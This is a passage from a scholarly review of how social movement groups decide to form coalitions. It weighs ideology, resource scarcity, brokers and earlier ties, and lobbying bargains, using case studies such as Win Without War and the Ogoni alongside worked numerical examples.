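This is strong evidence that a coalition can do without a shared account of the problem, but much weaker evidence that it can do without shared goals, because all the partners wanted a law against adulterated food. Their detailed goals still differed. The historian James Harvey Young describes controversy inside the coalition, in which farming and business groups sought an advantage over their competitors while consumer advocates wanted to protect public health. Congress had to find compromises before it could pass the act.

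Haydu disagrees with Gerhards and Rucht less than it seems. Groups in Berlin also had their own reasons for marching, and published them. But those that signed the joint text were endorsing a whole theory of the world economy, while the pure food groups only had to support a bill. A joint text that explains more gives groups more to disagree with. Some of Berlin's most radical groups marched against Reagan and the IMF without signing the leaflets, in some cases because they would not have accepted the leaflets' claims.

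### When the distance changes

Organizations sometimes change to become acceptable partners. Suffragists, for example, altered their rhetoric to win temperance allies. Van Dyke and Amos describe a Canadian group of older women, the Raging Grannies, who toned down their rowdy tactics and adopted mainstream dress to work with Indigenous environmental activists. The American Federation of Labor also broadened its policy agenda before it merged with its more expansive rival, the Congress of Industrial Organizations. In these cases, somebody presumably wanted the alliance before the organization changed, so the wish to cooperate partly created the ideological fit.

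White feminists also moved from trying to recruit women of color toward building coalitions and doing anti-racism work, according to Peck's (2018) history thesis on reproductive rights activism between 1977 and 1989. A coalition fits the ethos of organizing one's own better than recruitment does, because each community can keep its own organization.

Ideological distance between groups can also grow when neither has changed its views. Feminists for Life, an American group that opposes abortion, once worked with NOW on the Equal Rights Amendment and against sexual and domestic violence. It lost such partners, according to research by Kretschmer (2014) that Van Dyke and Amos report. Feminist organizations did not often discuss abortion in the early 1970s. After the Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the issue became central to the feminist movement,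 and activists who opposed abortion found themselves outside it.

Feminists for Life had never hidden its position. According to *Anti-abortion feminism*, an article in Radical Philosophy, the group's founders pledged to purge feminism of "anti-life sentiments and practices". So the disagreement existed from the beginning, but how much it mattered to the other groups changed. Anti-abortion feminists eventually became part of the anti-abortion movement, where they helped develop the argument that restrictions on abortion are good for women.

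This boundary is stricter for organizations than for individuals. According to The Nation's *Can a Feminist Be Pro-Life?*, opponents of abortion were welcome to join the 2017 Women's March, and some did, but they could not formally sponsor it. Listing an anti-abortion group as a sponsor would have associated the march with the group's views in a way that an individual's presence in the crowd did not.

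This case could also partly support the view that threats decide. *Roe* gave feminists a right to defend, and a group that wanted to abolish that right became an opponent. Ideology determined who was acceptable as an ally, but the change in the law helped determine which part of the ideology mattered.

### Taking up another movement's cause

If agreement helps groups within a movement cooperate, it may also make them more reluctant to engage with other movements. Wang, Rao and Soule studied when organizations take up other movements' causes, using data on more than 23,000 protest events in the United States between 1960 and 1995. According to *Building Broader Social Movements*, a summary of the study in *Contexts*, they tracked each movement's focus and cohesion from year to year. A movement has high focus if it concentrates on one claim or a few closely related ones, and high cohesion if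 its message and issues fit together well.

Organizations in cohesive, focused movements were less likely to adopt claims from other movements. The proposed reason is that a clear message gives a movement legitimacy, which it could lose by adding unrelated causes. Organizations that did borrow claims tended to take them from cohesive, focused movements. In the 1980s, for example, the women's movement lost cohesion and women's organizations increasingly aligned themselves with the peace movement.

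These results concern the claims groups make, not the coalitions they form. A women's group can protest against nuclear missiles without pooling resources with a peace group. Contexts also attributes the women's groups' move partly to their hope of attracting more resources and attention, which has little to do with ideology. But if the pattern carries over to coalitions, the movements whose members agree most with each other should be the hardest to bring into a cross-movement coalition.

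### Measuring ideological distance

These claims would be easier to test with a good measure of ideological distance, and the obvious starting point is the positions that organizations state in public. If two groups take positions on ten issues and disagree on one, and every issue counts equally, the distance between them is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A single disagreement can put two groups far apart, as the case of Feminists for Life shows. If the one disagreement is about abortion, and abortion comes to matter as much as the other nine issues combined, the distance rises to 0.5 even though neither group has changed any position. The distance is the sum of the weights of the issues on which the groups disagree, where the weights of all the issues add up to 1. A researcher therefore has to find out how much each issue matters to the groups and, as with threats, do so without looking at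 whether they cooperated.

Researchers can also compare the claims that groups make at protests. If one group makes four claims and another makes three, and they share two, there are five distinct claims in all and the overlap is 2/5, or 40 percent. This can be calculated for thousands of organizations. But groups that protest together will make some of the same claims, so the overlap may result from the coalition. Shared tactics raise the same problem. In *Social Movement Organizational Collaboration* (2012), Wang and Soule used statistical methods to separate the influence of partners from the tendency of similar groups to work together, and found that collaboration is an important way that tactics spread. As with network maps, researchers can address the problem by using records from before the groups first cooperated, if any exist.

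Researchers can also code longer texts. Gerhards and Rucht drew each Berlin leaflet as a diagram, with a point for each claim and arrows to show which problem was supposed to cause which. The diagram records how the leaflet explained the problem much better than a list of positions does. But it shows only what the signers were willing to endorse together, and they may have disagreed about much that the drafters left out. Coding also requires judgment. Gerhards and Rucht had to decide whether Women for Peace was a women's group or a peace group, and they classified it as a women's group because most of its members also worked on other women's issues.

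These measures are unlikely to detect different ideas of what activism is, because groups rarely publish a position on whether outsiders should act on their behalf or whether commitment is a personal matter. Roth relied partly on interviews with activists, and Lichterman on extensive fieldwork. Both methods can uncover such beliefs, but they would be hard to use on the thousands of organizations in a large data set.

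## The view that resources decide, and the dispute over scarcity and abundance

Even groups that agree about everything need people to attend the coalition's meetings and money to pay them. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how a shortage of money affects coalitions. Some think scarcity leads organizations to work together, because each lacks something another has. Others think it discourages coalitions, because joint work takes money and time, and because groups guard their donors more closely when donations are falling.

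Van Dyke and Amos cite ten works for the claim that coalitions are more likely when resources are plentiful, and three for the claim that groups join them to gain resources they lack. Staggenborg's research on pro-choice groups is on both lists, so the two claims may be less opposed than they seem.

### Why a shrinking field may divide

Zald and McCarthy expect competition and conflict between similar groups to increase when there is less spare money for them to raise. The amount available depends on the economy, the number of sympathizers and how well groups can reach them. The quarrel over the NAACP's initials fits this prediction, since it grew worse as money for civil rights declined. By contrast, when the ACLU took up new causes in the early 1970s, it began to compete with feminist and antiwar groups for supporters, but donations were growing and little open conflict followed.

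Zald and McCarthy use these cases to illustrate their hypothesis, so the cases don't test it. Conflict between two groups also doesn't mean they have no coalition, because they can quarrel over donors and still lobby together.

A more direct reason to expect fewer coalitions in hard times is that groups lack the resources for them. According to Van Dyke and Amos, groups that are short of money or time tend to use what they have to keep themselves going. Time can be harder to find than money. Research that ORS Impact reviewed found that people who worked long hours or had several jobs could not take part in local coalitions. Rural coalitions had fewer people to fill staff roles and relied more on volunteers.

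The effect of money is hard to separate from the effects of threats and opportunities. Zald and McCarthy suggest that alliances often form when a movement senses victory, because money is then easy to raise and no group's survival is in doubt. If Staggenborg is right that supporters also give more when they fear a loss, a threat could produce both the donations and the coalition. A researcher who measured only the donations would then overestimate their effect.

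Economic crises make the effect of scarcity hard to isolate, because they reduce groups' budgets and also give people something to protest about. Van Dyke and Amos cite research on Argentina, where political and economic crises led some women's groups to overcome differences of ideology and identity. The shared grievance may have brought these groups together despite their lack of money.

Hathaway and Meyer (1993) studied cooperation and competition among US disarmament groups that lobbied Congress in the 1980s. Van Dyke and Amos cite their work as evidence that both threats and plentiful resources encourage coalitions. They also cite it for the claim that a coalition can strain its members' resources and make them compete more. One plausible reason is that allied groups present the same message to the same people, who then see less need to support both. If so, groups that allied when resources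 were plentiful may find it harder to stay together once resources become scarce.

### What each partner lacks

The best argument that scarcity unites groups is that each can offer resources the other would find slow or expensive to acquire. Van Dyke and Amos describe a study by Chung (2001) of Korean immigrants and African Americans in Los Angeles who formed a coalition over public space. The Korean immigrants had more money, while the African American community had more skilled activists and more ties to other organizations because of its long history of organizing.

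This case shows the value of having different resources more than the effect of scarcity. Two prosperous groups may still gain a great deal from combining if one has lawyers and the other has members, but two groups that both have skilled activists and no money can't solve their main problem, the lack of money, that way.

Zald and McCarthy also think that groups with different but compatible specialties are more likely to keep cooperating than groups that use the same tactics. They explain the NAACP's legal help for the Freedom Riders this way. So although they expect a shortage of money to cause conflict, they agree with Chung about complementary strengths.

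Competition may itself produce such strengths. *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries* (2008), a study of peace, women's and environmental organizations, found that competition leads organizations to specialize more in their tactics and goals. Levitsky (2007), in *Niche Activism*, argues that specialization can create a unified movement identity. Together, the two studies suggest that rivalry can lead to cooperation, as groups specialize to avoid competing and then become useful to each other. This would probably take years, so it would be little help to a group that has just lost a grant.

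### Groups that fear for their survival

Political scientists have used surveys to test the link between scarcity and coalitions. Hanegraaff and Pritoni (2019), in *United in fear*, analyzed answers from about 3,000 interest groups, including business associations and citizen groups. The groups were based in Belgium, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Sweden, or worked at the European Union level. Hanegraaff and Pritoni argue that groups prefer to lobby alone, and that coalitions are a fallback for those too weak to do so.

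Groups in the survey rated how severely declining funding opportunities threatened their survival and reported how often in the past year they had been involved in establishing coalitions with like-minded organizations. Of the most worried groups, 38 percent had done so at least once every three months, compared with 24 percent of the less worried groups.

The difference is smaller once the analysis controls for budget, type of group, country and other characteristics. Hanegraaff and Pritoni scored the frequency of coalition building from 1 (never) to 5 (weekly), where 2 means once a year and 3 means once every three months. The predicted score rises from 2.05 for groups with no fear to 2.33 for groups with a lot. The simple correlation between fear and coalition building is 0.12, so fear alone accounts for little more than 1 percent of the variation. The results on funding also come from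 a smaller sample than the headline figure, because they leave out Sweden and the EU-level groups. The fullest analysis covers 1,238 groups.

The same survey also supports the opposite view, because groups with larger budgets formed coalitions more often. In the fullest analysis, going from the smallest budget in the survey (about €5,000) to the largest (about €10 million) has a larger estimated effect than going from no fear to the greatest fear.

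Hanegraaff and Pritoni reply that whether a group joins a coalition depends on how strong it feels compared with its competitors, and that rich groups mostly compete with other rich groups. They point out that the estimated effect of budget falls by roughly half when they add the measures of perceived weakness. But adding those measures also removes many groups from the analysis, including all those in Sweden, where coalitions were most common, so some of the fall may come from the change of sample.

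A survey taken at one time also can't show whether the fear or the coalition work came first. Frequent coalition work might cause the fear by using up a group's money or making the group less distinctive to donors. Groups that had already closed for lack of money could not answer, so the survey can't show whether they had sought partners.

Hanegraaff and Pritoni think coalitions help struggling groups by introducing them to new supporters. The survey offers only modest evidence for this. About 22 percent of groups had raised funds jointly and 20 percent had swapped lists of supporters, while 71 percent had issued joint statements or position papers. Joint statements may bring a group some attention, but they raise money only very indirectly.

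Joint statements also cost little, which may explain part of the disagreement over scarcity. A group that fears bankruptcy can sign several statements a year but would struggle to lend two employees to a permanent office. Such groups might therefore increase the number of coalitions that a survey counts, while expensive coalitions still depend on somebody having money, as the Wisconsin network of unions and environmental groups depended on the unions.

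### Later findings

Later research mostly finds that weaker groups are more likely to join coalitions, with some important exceptions. In *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano (2025) reviewed political science articles published between 1985 and 2023 and found 16 that tested why individual groups or lobbyists form or join coalitions. The hypothesis that weaker groups are more likely to do so held up in 11 of 12 tests, and the opposite hypothesis held up in 5 of 7.

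These counts should not be read as a tally of support for each view, because one article can contain several tests, and weakness can mean a lack of influence as well as a lack of money. The review also includes the survey by Hanegraaff and Pritoni, so it is not an independent check on that survey.

Pritoni and colleagues suggest that groups with middling resources may join coalitions most often, because the poorest groups have too little to offer and the richest have no need to compromise. This would explain why some researchers find more coalitions as groups get richer and others find fewer, since they would have studied different parts of the range. The idea is still a conjecture, but researchers could test it by comparing poor, middling and rich groups in the same field.

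Competition for money has discouraged coalitions less than many expected. *Lobbying makes (strange) bedfellows*, by Jan Beyers and Iskander De Bruycker, examines coalitions on 72 policies proposed by the European Commission. According to Hanegraaff and Pritoni, that study and earlier work by Hojnacki found, to the researchers' surprise, that groups facing more competition joined coalitions more often. Hanegraaff and Pritoni found the same when they asked groups how much they competed for members, donations and government funding.

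This doesn't fit well with the view that rivals keep their distance, but the reason may simply be that a field with many competitors also has many possible partners. Dobbins and Labanino add in *A Valiant, but Futile Strategy* that a lone group in a crowded field struggles to get noticed, so lobbying with others may help it to be heard. They study interest groups in Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovenia, and report that opposition groups in the region have formed coalitions as declining democracy reduced their access to policymakers. This loss of access might have led the groups to seek allies even if they had plenty of money.

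Poorer groups may also gain more from cooperation, as *Success through cooperation* (Junk 2019) found among advocates in five European countries. A poor group would then have much more reason to propose a partnership than a rich group would have to accept it.

### One cut, two decisions

Much of the dispute comes from different meanings of "scarcity". Zald and McCarthy write about the total money available to a movement, while Hanegraaff and Pritoni asked each group about its own prospects. A movement can attract more money every year while one of its organizations goes broke. Neither measure shows whether two groups have complementary strengths, or whether their funders would rather pay for joint or separate work.

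An invented example shows why these differences matter. Two tenants' groups are considering a joint campaign. Group A has many dues-paying members and hires outside lawyers when it needs them. Group B has its own lawyers but few members, and depends on foundation grants. Then both lose 30 percent of their income. The table shows what joining would be worth to each group, compared with working alone.

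| | A before the cut | A after the cut | B before the cut | B after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the partner's help | +10 | +25 | +20 | +20 |
| Staff time | −12 | −15 | −12 | −15 |
| Donations or grants lost by sharing credit | −2 | −2 | −4 | −15 |
| Net value of joining | −4 | +8 | +4 | −10 |

The cut makes staff time more valuable to both groups. Group A can no longer afford to hire lawyers, so access to Group B's lawyers is worth much more to it, and its members will keep paying their dues even if it shares the credit for a victory. Group B gains the same help as before, but it needs a record of its own to win one of the fewer remaining grants. The cut therefore makes joining worthwhile for A but a mistake for B.

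No coalition forms at either time, because A refuses before the cut and B refuses after it. A survey in either year would find one of the two groups willing. A researcher might conclude that money had no effect, even though the cut changed both groups' decisions.

Groups in different movements often rely on different donors, so they should lose less by sharing credit than groups in the same movement do. This may be why Van Dyke, in the study of American campuses, found that resources mattered for coalitions within a movement but not for those across movements.

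### What funders reward

In this example, a foundation could change the result by offering a joint grant worth 12 to each group. Joining would then be worth 2 to Group B after the cut, and the coalition could go ahead. Zald and McCarthy likewise expect cooperation when a funder gives grants to coalitions, and conflict when it chooses one proposal from many competing organizations.

The rules for grants can matter more than the amount of money. Zald and McCarthy cite Lawson's research on the tenants' movement in New York City, where increased funding from foundations and other institutions supported a wider variety of organizations but also increased the competition between them. This suggests that abundance alone does not bring groups together. Zald and McCarthy argue that when there are only a few such funders, groups that get no money start to attack the legitimacy of those that do.

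Some funders have created alliances themselves. The Ford Foundation funded the Southwest Council of La Raza, which was meant to get Mexican American organizations in several states to act together. The council funded and directed local boards whose members came from existing organizations.

Funders tend to favor unity because they see duplicated work as wasteful. Zald and McCarthy warn that what funders prefer may not be what makes a movement effective. A coalition that exists mainly to qualify for a grant is fragile, since its members may have little reason to stay together when the grant ends.

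### The Ogoni and their allies

Partners with complementary strengths may still have very unequal bargaining power. The political scientist Clifford Bob examines this problem in *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005). According to Van Dyke and Amos, Bob suggests that movements of disadvantaged people increasingly turn to international organizations because they feel too weak to win on their own. The Ogoni were in this position when they played down their demand for self-government to win allies abroad.

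The Ogoni stressed pollution rather than self-government. Pollution was a much better fit for environmental organizations such as Greenpeace and the Sierra Club, whose supporters had not joined to change how Nigeria was governed.

The Ogoni adapted, probably because they had fewer alternatives than Greenpeace. A large international organization can choose among many causes, while a small people in the Niger Delta can't easily replace Greenpeace. Complementary strengths can explain why such an alliance forms, but the partners' alternatives help determine whose demands it adopts.

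The Ogoni did have one scarce resource: a leader, Ken Saro-Wiwa, who was skilled at dealing with the media and presenting a message. Other peoples in the area had similar grievances but failed to win international partners, largely because they had no such leader. Need alone was evidently not enough to attract help, which fits the idea that groups with the least to offer get left out.

Unequal resources sometimes work in the smaller partner's favor. Zald and McCarthy expect a movement's leading organization to contribute more than its proportional share to large events, which lets a small group take part in a march it could not have paid for. The small group is in a weaker position in a long campaign, where the larger partner can threaten to withdraw its money. Van Dyke and Amos note that rich organizations may try to control a coalition, and that even the suspicion of this can cause conflict.

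Van Dyke and Amos also report Bob's finding that international partners can help a local movement succeed. The Ogoni may therefore have been better off with allies who cared mostly about pollution than with none. This is hard to test by comparing the Ogoni with neighboring peoples who found no partners, because those peoples also lacked a leader like Saro-Wiwa, who could have contributed to any difference in how they fared.

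## The view that brokers and earlier ties decide

Threats, shared aims and complementary resources are much more common than coalitions. In any large city, dozens of groups dislike the same government, want similar things and could use each other's members or lawyers, yet most never work together. Some researchers therefore think that groups usually fail to form coalitions because they lack a person or organization that both sides already trust.

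Trust matters because coalition partners are often rivals. A partner could take all the credit, make its own deal with the government or approach the other group's donors. A group can read a stranger's public positions but can't easily find out in advance whether the stranger keeps agreements. Someone who has worked with both groups may know whether it does.

Van Dyke and Amos cite ten works for the claim that social ties influence which organizations take part in a coalition, and write that the importance of bridge builders, their term for brokers, "cannot be overstated". They also acknowledge that groups with no connections sometimes form alliances, so ties aren't necessary. Ties aren't sufficient either, because most movement leaders know people in several groups that they have never campaigned with. If brokers determine whether a coalition forms, they must do more than introduce people.

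### What a broker does

A broker passes information between groups. Van Dyke and Amos describe research by Carty (2004) on a strike at a Mexican factory that made clothing for Nike. The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions, put the strikers in touch with sympathetic American college students. The students put Nike's contracts with their universities at risk, and Nike pressed the factory to improve working conditions. Without the federation, the students might never have known they could help.

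News can also arrive too late. In the 1960s, American supporters of the Northern Irish civil rights movement sometimes learned of their partners' protests only from the newspaper, and such communication failures contributed to the coalition's collapse.

Once two groups are in touch, they may still need a broker who knows both well enough to find a demand they can share. Suppose that environmentalists want to shut down a dangerous unit at a refinery, and the refinery's union sees this as a threat to its members' jobs. A former refinery worker who now campaigns on pollution might notice that both sides would accept a demand for more inspections and a larger maintenance crew, which neither would have to change its values to support.

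The broker also vouches for each side to the other. Suppose a group would gain 10 from a coalition if its partner kept its word and lose 15 if the partner did not. If the group thinks the chances are even, joining is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5, and it should refuse. If a trusted broker convinces the group that the chance of its partner keeping its word is 80 percent, joining is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5, even though the threat, the groups' aims and their budgets have not changed. This only works if the broker has something to lose by being wrong, such as a reputation with both groups.

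After the coalition forms, the broker helps settle quarrels. Van Dyke and Amos cite Silke Roth's 2003 work on labor and women's groups for the finding that bridging organizations can defuse conflict between partners. They also quote Arnold (2011), who argues that social ties help partners anticipate each other's preferences, which should prevent some quarrels from starting.

A few organizations do this work full time, including the hubs of some arms campaigns. Crisis Action builds coalitions to protect civilians in war zones. Its handbook, *Creative Coalitions*, advises brokers to maintain relationships constantly so that they survive specific disagreements. Crisis Action charges most of its partners a small fee. The fees make up less than 10 percent of its income and, according to the handbook, serve mainly to secure the partners' commitment.

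### Nine pairs and one broker

An invented network shows how much can depend on a single broker. Three student groups all have ties to each other, and so do three veterans' groups, but no student group has a direct tie to a veterans' group. One broker has ties to all six. Each student group could team up with any veterans' group, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 possible pairs. The table shows how those nine pairs are connected as the network changes.

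| | Direct tie | Path through one go-between | Path through two go-betweens | No path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker present | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Broker leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Broker present, one direct tie forms | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Broker leaves after the direct tie forms | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When the broker leaves the original network, all nine pairs lose their only connection. The ties inside each cluster remain, so the student groups may hardly notice the loss until they need the veterans.

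A direct tie between one student group and one veterans' group seems to make little difference while the broker is there, but it keeps every pair of groups connected if the broker leaves. Some of the paths between them are long, and an assurance passed through two go-betweens is probably worth less than one from a friend. The two groups with the direct tie also become the new brokers, so if either withdraws, the clusters separate again.

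Network researchers often measure a broker's position by its "betweenness", the number of pairs whose shortest path runs through it. If a pair has two equally short paths, each go-between gets half a point. The broker scores 9 in the original network. After the direct tie forms, one pair no longer needs a go-between, four pairs can use either the broker or one of the newly tied groups, and four still need the broker. The broker's score falls by a third, to 4 × ½ + 4 × 1 = 6.

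### The founding of Win Without War

The best-known study of ties in a particular coalition is Catherine Corrigall-Brown and David Meyer's *The Prehistory of a Coalition*, a chapter in *Strategic Alliances* (edited by Van Dyke and McCammon, 2010). It examines the origins of Win Without War, which formed in 2002 to oppose a US invasion of Iraq. According to Van Dyke and Amos, Corrigall-Brown and Meyer found that past collaborations between organizations and the social connections of five key activists explain which organizations joined.

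*Mainstreaming the Antiwar Movement?*, a December 2002 report in The Nation, describes the recruiting. On October 26, the radical coalition ANSWER held a large rally in Washington where speakers opposed the war but also demanded an end to capitalism and Zionism. David Cortright and several other activists decided the movement needed a more mainstream coalition. Cortright had led SANE, then the largest peace organization in the United States, from 1977 to 1987. He recruited the NAACP, the National Council of Churches, NOW and MoveOn, among others.

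Meanwhile, the actor Mike Farrell and the film producer Robert Greenwald were collecting signatures in Hollywood. They emailed their friends, who emailed theirs, and about a hundred entertainers joined. The two efforts merged in November, and the organizers planned to announce the coalition on December 11, less than seven weeks after the rally. Organizations that had to get to know each other first would have struggled to move so fast.

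Ties explain who joined the coalition better than when it formed. Cortright and many of his contacts had been active for decades, so their ties can't explain why they formed this coalition in late 2002, but the approaching war and the October rally can. Unsurprisingly, organizers in a hurry called people they knew. Groups that nobody called had no chance to accept or refuse, and some might have joined if a stranger had asked.

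Guenther's (2010) comparison of two East German towns, which Van Dyke and Amos report, supports the same distinction. After German reunification, a women's group in one town looked for partners in a Swedish city with which local feminists already had ties. Feminists in the other town, who had no such ties, looked for partners in West Germany. Feminists in both towns wanted allies, and earlier ties influenced where they looked.

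Groups with ties to the same people don't always join the same coalition. MERIP (2003), a publication on Middle East politics, describes Cortright as a key figure behind both Win Without War and United for Peace and Justice, but the two remained separate campaigns. Win Without War was still campaigning under its own name in mid-2026, long after United for Peace and Justice had become a looser network.

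Past contact can even keep groups apart. Inside Higher Ed traces the antagonism between United for Peace and Justice and ANSWER partly to 1990 and 1991, before either existed, when similar coalitions divided along comparable lines over the first Gulf War. A researcher who counted every past contact as a tie would have expected these activists to work together readily.

### People who belong to two movements

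Brokers should matter most between movements whose members seldom meet. In *Coalitions across the Class Divide*, Rose (2000) studied labor, environmental and peace organizations. Van Dyke and Amos report that class divisions made it hard for these organizations to work together, and that bridge builders played a critical part in overcoming those divisions.

Obach (2004), in a book on unions and environmentalists, also found that brokers influence whether coalitions form and who joins. A later chapter by Obach in *Strategic Alliances* suggests one reason these two movements need brokers. The US government handles labor and environmental protection in separate policy arenas, which inhibits cooperation even on issues that concern both movements. A union lobbyist and an environmental lobbyist may therefore work in the same city for years without dealing with each other.

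Rose and Obach give little support to the idea that brokers alone decide whether coalitions form. Van Dyke and Amos cite both books as evidence that threats and opportunities encourage coalitions. They also cite Obach's book for the effects of plentiful resources and of organizations that work on several issues. A broker between unions and environmentalists probably achieves more when a bill threatens both groups and someone can pay for the meetings.

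An organization can also be a broker because of its members. In *Hybrid Activism*, Heaney and Rojas (2014) examined the US antiwar movement after 2001, focusing on what they call hybrid organizations, whose identity spans two or more movements or issues. A group of trade unionists against the war would be an example. They used surveys of demonstrators and the network of contacts between antiwar organizations.

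Heaney and Rojas found that people with experience in other movements were more likely to join hybrid organizations. Hybrid organizations also held more central positions in the contact network and brought more participants to demonstrations. Heaney and Rojas did not find that a mixed identity put off supporters who wanted a group devoted to peace alone.

These measures come closer to showing brokers at work than a history written from leaders' recollections can. But contacts and turnout don't establish that a coalition exists, since a group could have a central position, bring many people to a march and still refuse to share its budget or mailing list. The results therefore support the view that hybrid organizations are well placed to build coalitions, but are weaker evidence of how often these organizations do so.

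### A strike without allies

If brokers matter, likely partners should often fail to form a coalition when they have no broker. *Gender, class and the interaction between social movements* (Ferree and Roth 1998) examines the standard example, a strike by day care workers in West Berlin in the winter of 1989–90. The strikers got little support from feminists or the labor movement, and the strike eventually failed.

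Ferree and Roth compare inclusive solidarity, which extends to people in other movements, with exclusive solidarity, which does not. They argue that the organizations and structures that could have supported an inclusive appeal were weak. Van Dyke and Amos point to the lack of bridge builders.

This account is plausible and adds to the point that feminists were busy with other issues, because a broker might have changed which issues they worked on. Established contacts may well have helped activists in the same city organize the 1988 march against the IMF.

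Still, the case is weaker evidence for brokers than it first appears. The labor movement also gave little help, although the striking workers must have had at least some contacts there, so a lack of acquaintance probably wasn't what kept the unions away. The Berlin Wall had also opened in November 1989, and feminists in the city suddenly had much else to think about, so even a well-connected broker might have failed that winter.

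### Which came first

Groups with earlier ties often form coalitions, but the ties may not be the reason. They may instead reflect shared views, which would have brought the groups together anyway.

In a hypothetical set of 200 pairs of groups, 100 pairs have similar views and 100 have different views. Among the pairs with similar views, 80 have earlier ties and 20 do not, and half of each set forms a coalition. Among the pairs with different views, 20 have earlier ties and 80 do not, and 10 percent of each set forms a coalition. Altogether, 42 of the 100 pairs with ties form coalitions (40 plus 2), compared with 18 of the 100 pairs without ties (10 plus 8). Ties seem to more than double the rate, although they make no difference within either the similar pairs or the different pairs.

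A map of ties may partly reflect who dislikes whom. ORS Impact's review for the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) describes research by Henry and colleagues, who found that people with shared beliefs often collaborate because they want to avoid those with opposing beliefs. The review also describes research on politically divided communities where only one side took part in a coalition, especially early on.

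Comparing only pairs with similar views may not separate the effect of ties from that of ideology, because ties can change views as well. Obach (1999) found that working together led unions and environmental groups in the Wisconsin network to take up issues on which they had previously taken no position. A researcher who measured their views afterwards would see natural allies and attribute to ideology what contact had produced.

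Coalitions also create ties. Van Dyke and Amos describe a study by Cullen (2005) of groups working on European Union policy, in which continued cooperation strengthened both individual and organizational ties, which then helped keep the coalition going. Heaney and Rojas found in *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* that the breakup of the coalition between United for Peace and Justice and ANSWER weakened ties between former partners.

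The collaborations that Corrigall-Brown and Meyer examined came before Win Without War, so that coalition could not have produced them. But an earlier collaboration is often itself a coalition, and its origin also needs explaining. If the same organizations joined forces in the 1980s because they feared nuclear war, that threat may have created the ties that later helped them respond to another one. Threats would then have lasting effects partly through ties, and it would make little sense to ask which of the two determines whether coalitions form.

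### Brokers who keep groups apart

A broker may also have reasons not to bring groups together. In *Structural Holes* (1992), the sociologist Ronald Burt argued that people in business can profit from being the only link between others. In the invented network above, introducing just one student group to one veterans' group cut the broker's score from 9 to 6. A broker who depends on that position for a salary, a grant or influence might prefer to pass messages between groups indefinitely rather than introduce them.

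Such a broker could still help a coalition form, but the coalition would be fragile, because its members would have no ties to each other if the broker left. Researchers who count only the coalitions that brokers helped create will miss introductions that never took place.

Some brokers behave differently. Crisis Action's handbook lists closer relationships with distant peers and new allies among the benefits the organization offers its partners, and a broker that advertises introductions has a reason to make them. But the handbook is the organization's own account. A better check would be whether former partners kept working together without Crisis Action.

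Groups can also meet without a broker. Van Dyke and Amos describe the World Social Forum, an international gathering of progressive groups, as a place where organizations form new alliances. They cite research that credits the forum with generating the worldwide protests against the Iraq war in February 2003. They also cite similar research on the far right, where music festivals, Bible studies and internet chatrooms have linked racist groups that were historically separate. Someone still has to organize the gathering, but the organizer need not know or vouch for everyone who comes.

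### How to test it

A convincing test would begin with a list of all the groups that might join a coalition, including those that nobody invited. Researchers would record the groups' ties and views before a threat or opportunity appeared, then see which pairs formed coalitions. They would also need to record invitations, to distinguish groups that refused from groups that never heard about the plan.

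Even then, groups with ties might differ from other groups in unmeasured ways. Researchers could address this by looking for brokers who left for reasons unrelated to the movement, such as illness or a spouse's new job. If brokers matter, pairs of groups connected only through such a person should cooperate less afterwards, and the drop should be much smaller for pairs with another connection. Both kinds of pairs would have lost the same broker, so the comparison would also account for the loss of that person's ordinary work.

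An experiment would be a cleaner test. A foundation could identify pairs of groups with similar aims and no ties, choose half of the pairs by lot, and pay for a trusted go-between to work with them for a year. Researchers would then compare how often the two sets of pairs formed coalitions over the next several years. Choosing by lot would make the two sets alike on average in their views, budgets and exposure to threats. Researchers could also see whether ties have any effect in quiet years, or only once a hostile bill is introduced.

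The go-between would have to stay out of the later decision to form a coalition. Otherwise, the experiment would test the value of an extra organizer rather than a tie. A year of paid introductions also may not produce the kind of trust Cortright's contacts had built over decades, so older ties might still matter even if the experiment found no effect.

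## The view that coalitions are a calculated bargain: lobbying in Washington and Brussels

The environmental justice groups and oil associations that opposed the same ethanol rule in 2018 did not have to trust each other much or agree about anything else. Professional lobbyists often work this way, so many political scientists treat a coalition as a bargain. In this view, an organization's staff join when they expect to gain more than they give up, and they decide again on the next issue.

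Researchers have tested this view mostly in Washington and Brussels. Of the 80 articles on lobbying coalitions that Pritoni and colleagues reviewed, 41 covered the United States and 25 the European Union.

### The terms of the bargain

On this view, a group should join a coalition if

(P − Q) × V + S > M + A + R

where:

- P is the chance of winning if the group joins, and Q is the chance if it stays out.
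- V is what a win is worth to the group.
- S is the value of side benefits that only members get, such as inside information.
- M is the extra money and staff time that joining takes. It can be negative, because sharing the work may save the group money.
- A is the loss of autonomy, meaning the value of whatever the group gives up to reach a common position.
- R is the damage to reputation, including lost credit, a less distinct identity and supporters who object to the partners.

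Suppose a nurses' association values a law on hospital staffing at 200. Joining a coalition would raise the chance of passing it from 30 to 40 percent, which is worth 20, and would bring side benefits worth 5. If M is 8, A is 6 and R is 4, the association should join, because the benefits total 25 and the drawbacks total 18. If the partners then insist on dropping the clause the nurses care about most, and A rises to 15, the drawbacks total 27 and the association should stay out.

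Most of the other explanations fit into this inequality. A threat raises V, an opportunity can widen the gap between P and Q, ideological distance raises A and R, and a shortage of staff raises M. A trusted broker makes P easier to estimate. The bargain view is therefore more compatible with the others than it seems. It adds the claims that groups decide issue by issue and that a partner's differences can be an advantage as well as an obstacle.

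Like the explanation from threats, the bargain view is easy to defend after the fact. Nobody can observe V or R directly, so a researcher who sees a group join can always conclude that R must have been small.

### Why join if others will do the work

One more member barely changes a large coalition's chance of winning, so a group does little for its cause by joining, however much it cares about the issue. It needs side benefits to make joining worthwhile.

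Hula's 1999 book *Lobbying Together* draws on 130 interviews with lobbyists and group leaders in transportation, education and civil rights. In Dwidar's summary, groups with policy goals join coalitions to save money, shape proposals and define the debate. Others join to get inside information or to show public support for an ally. A group that stays out can still benefit from a law the coalition helps pass, but it misses the meetings where members learn what a committee is planning.

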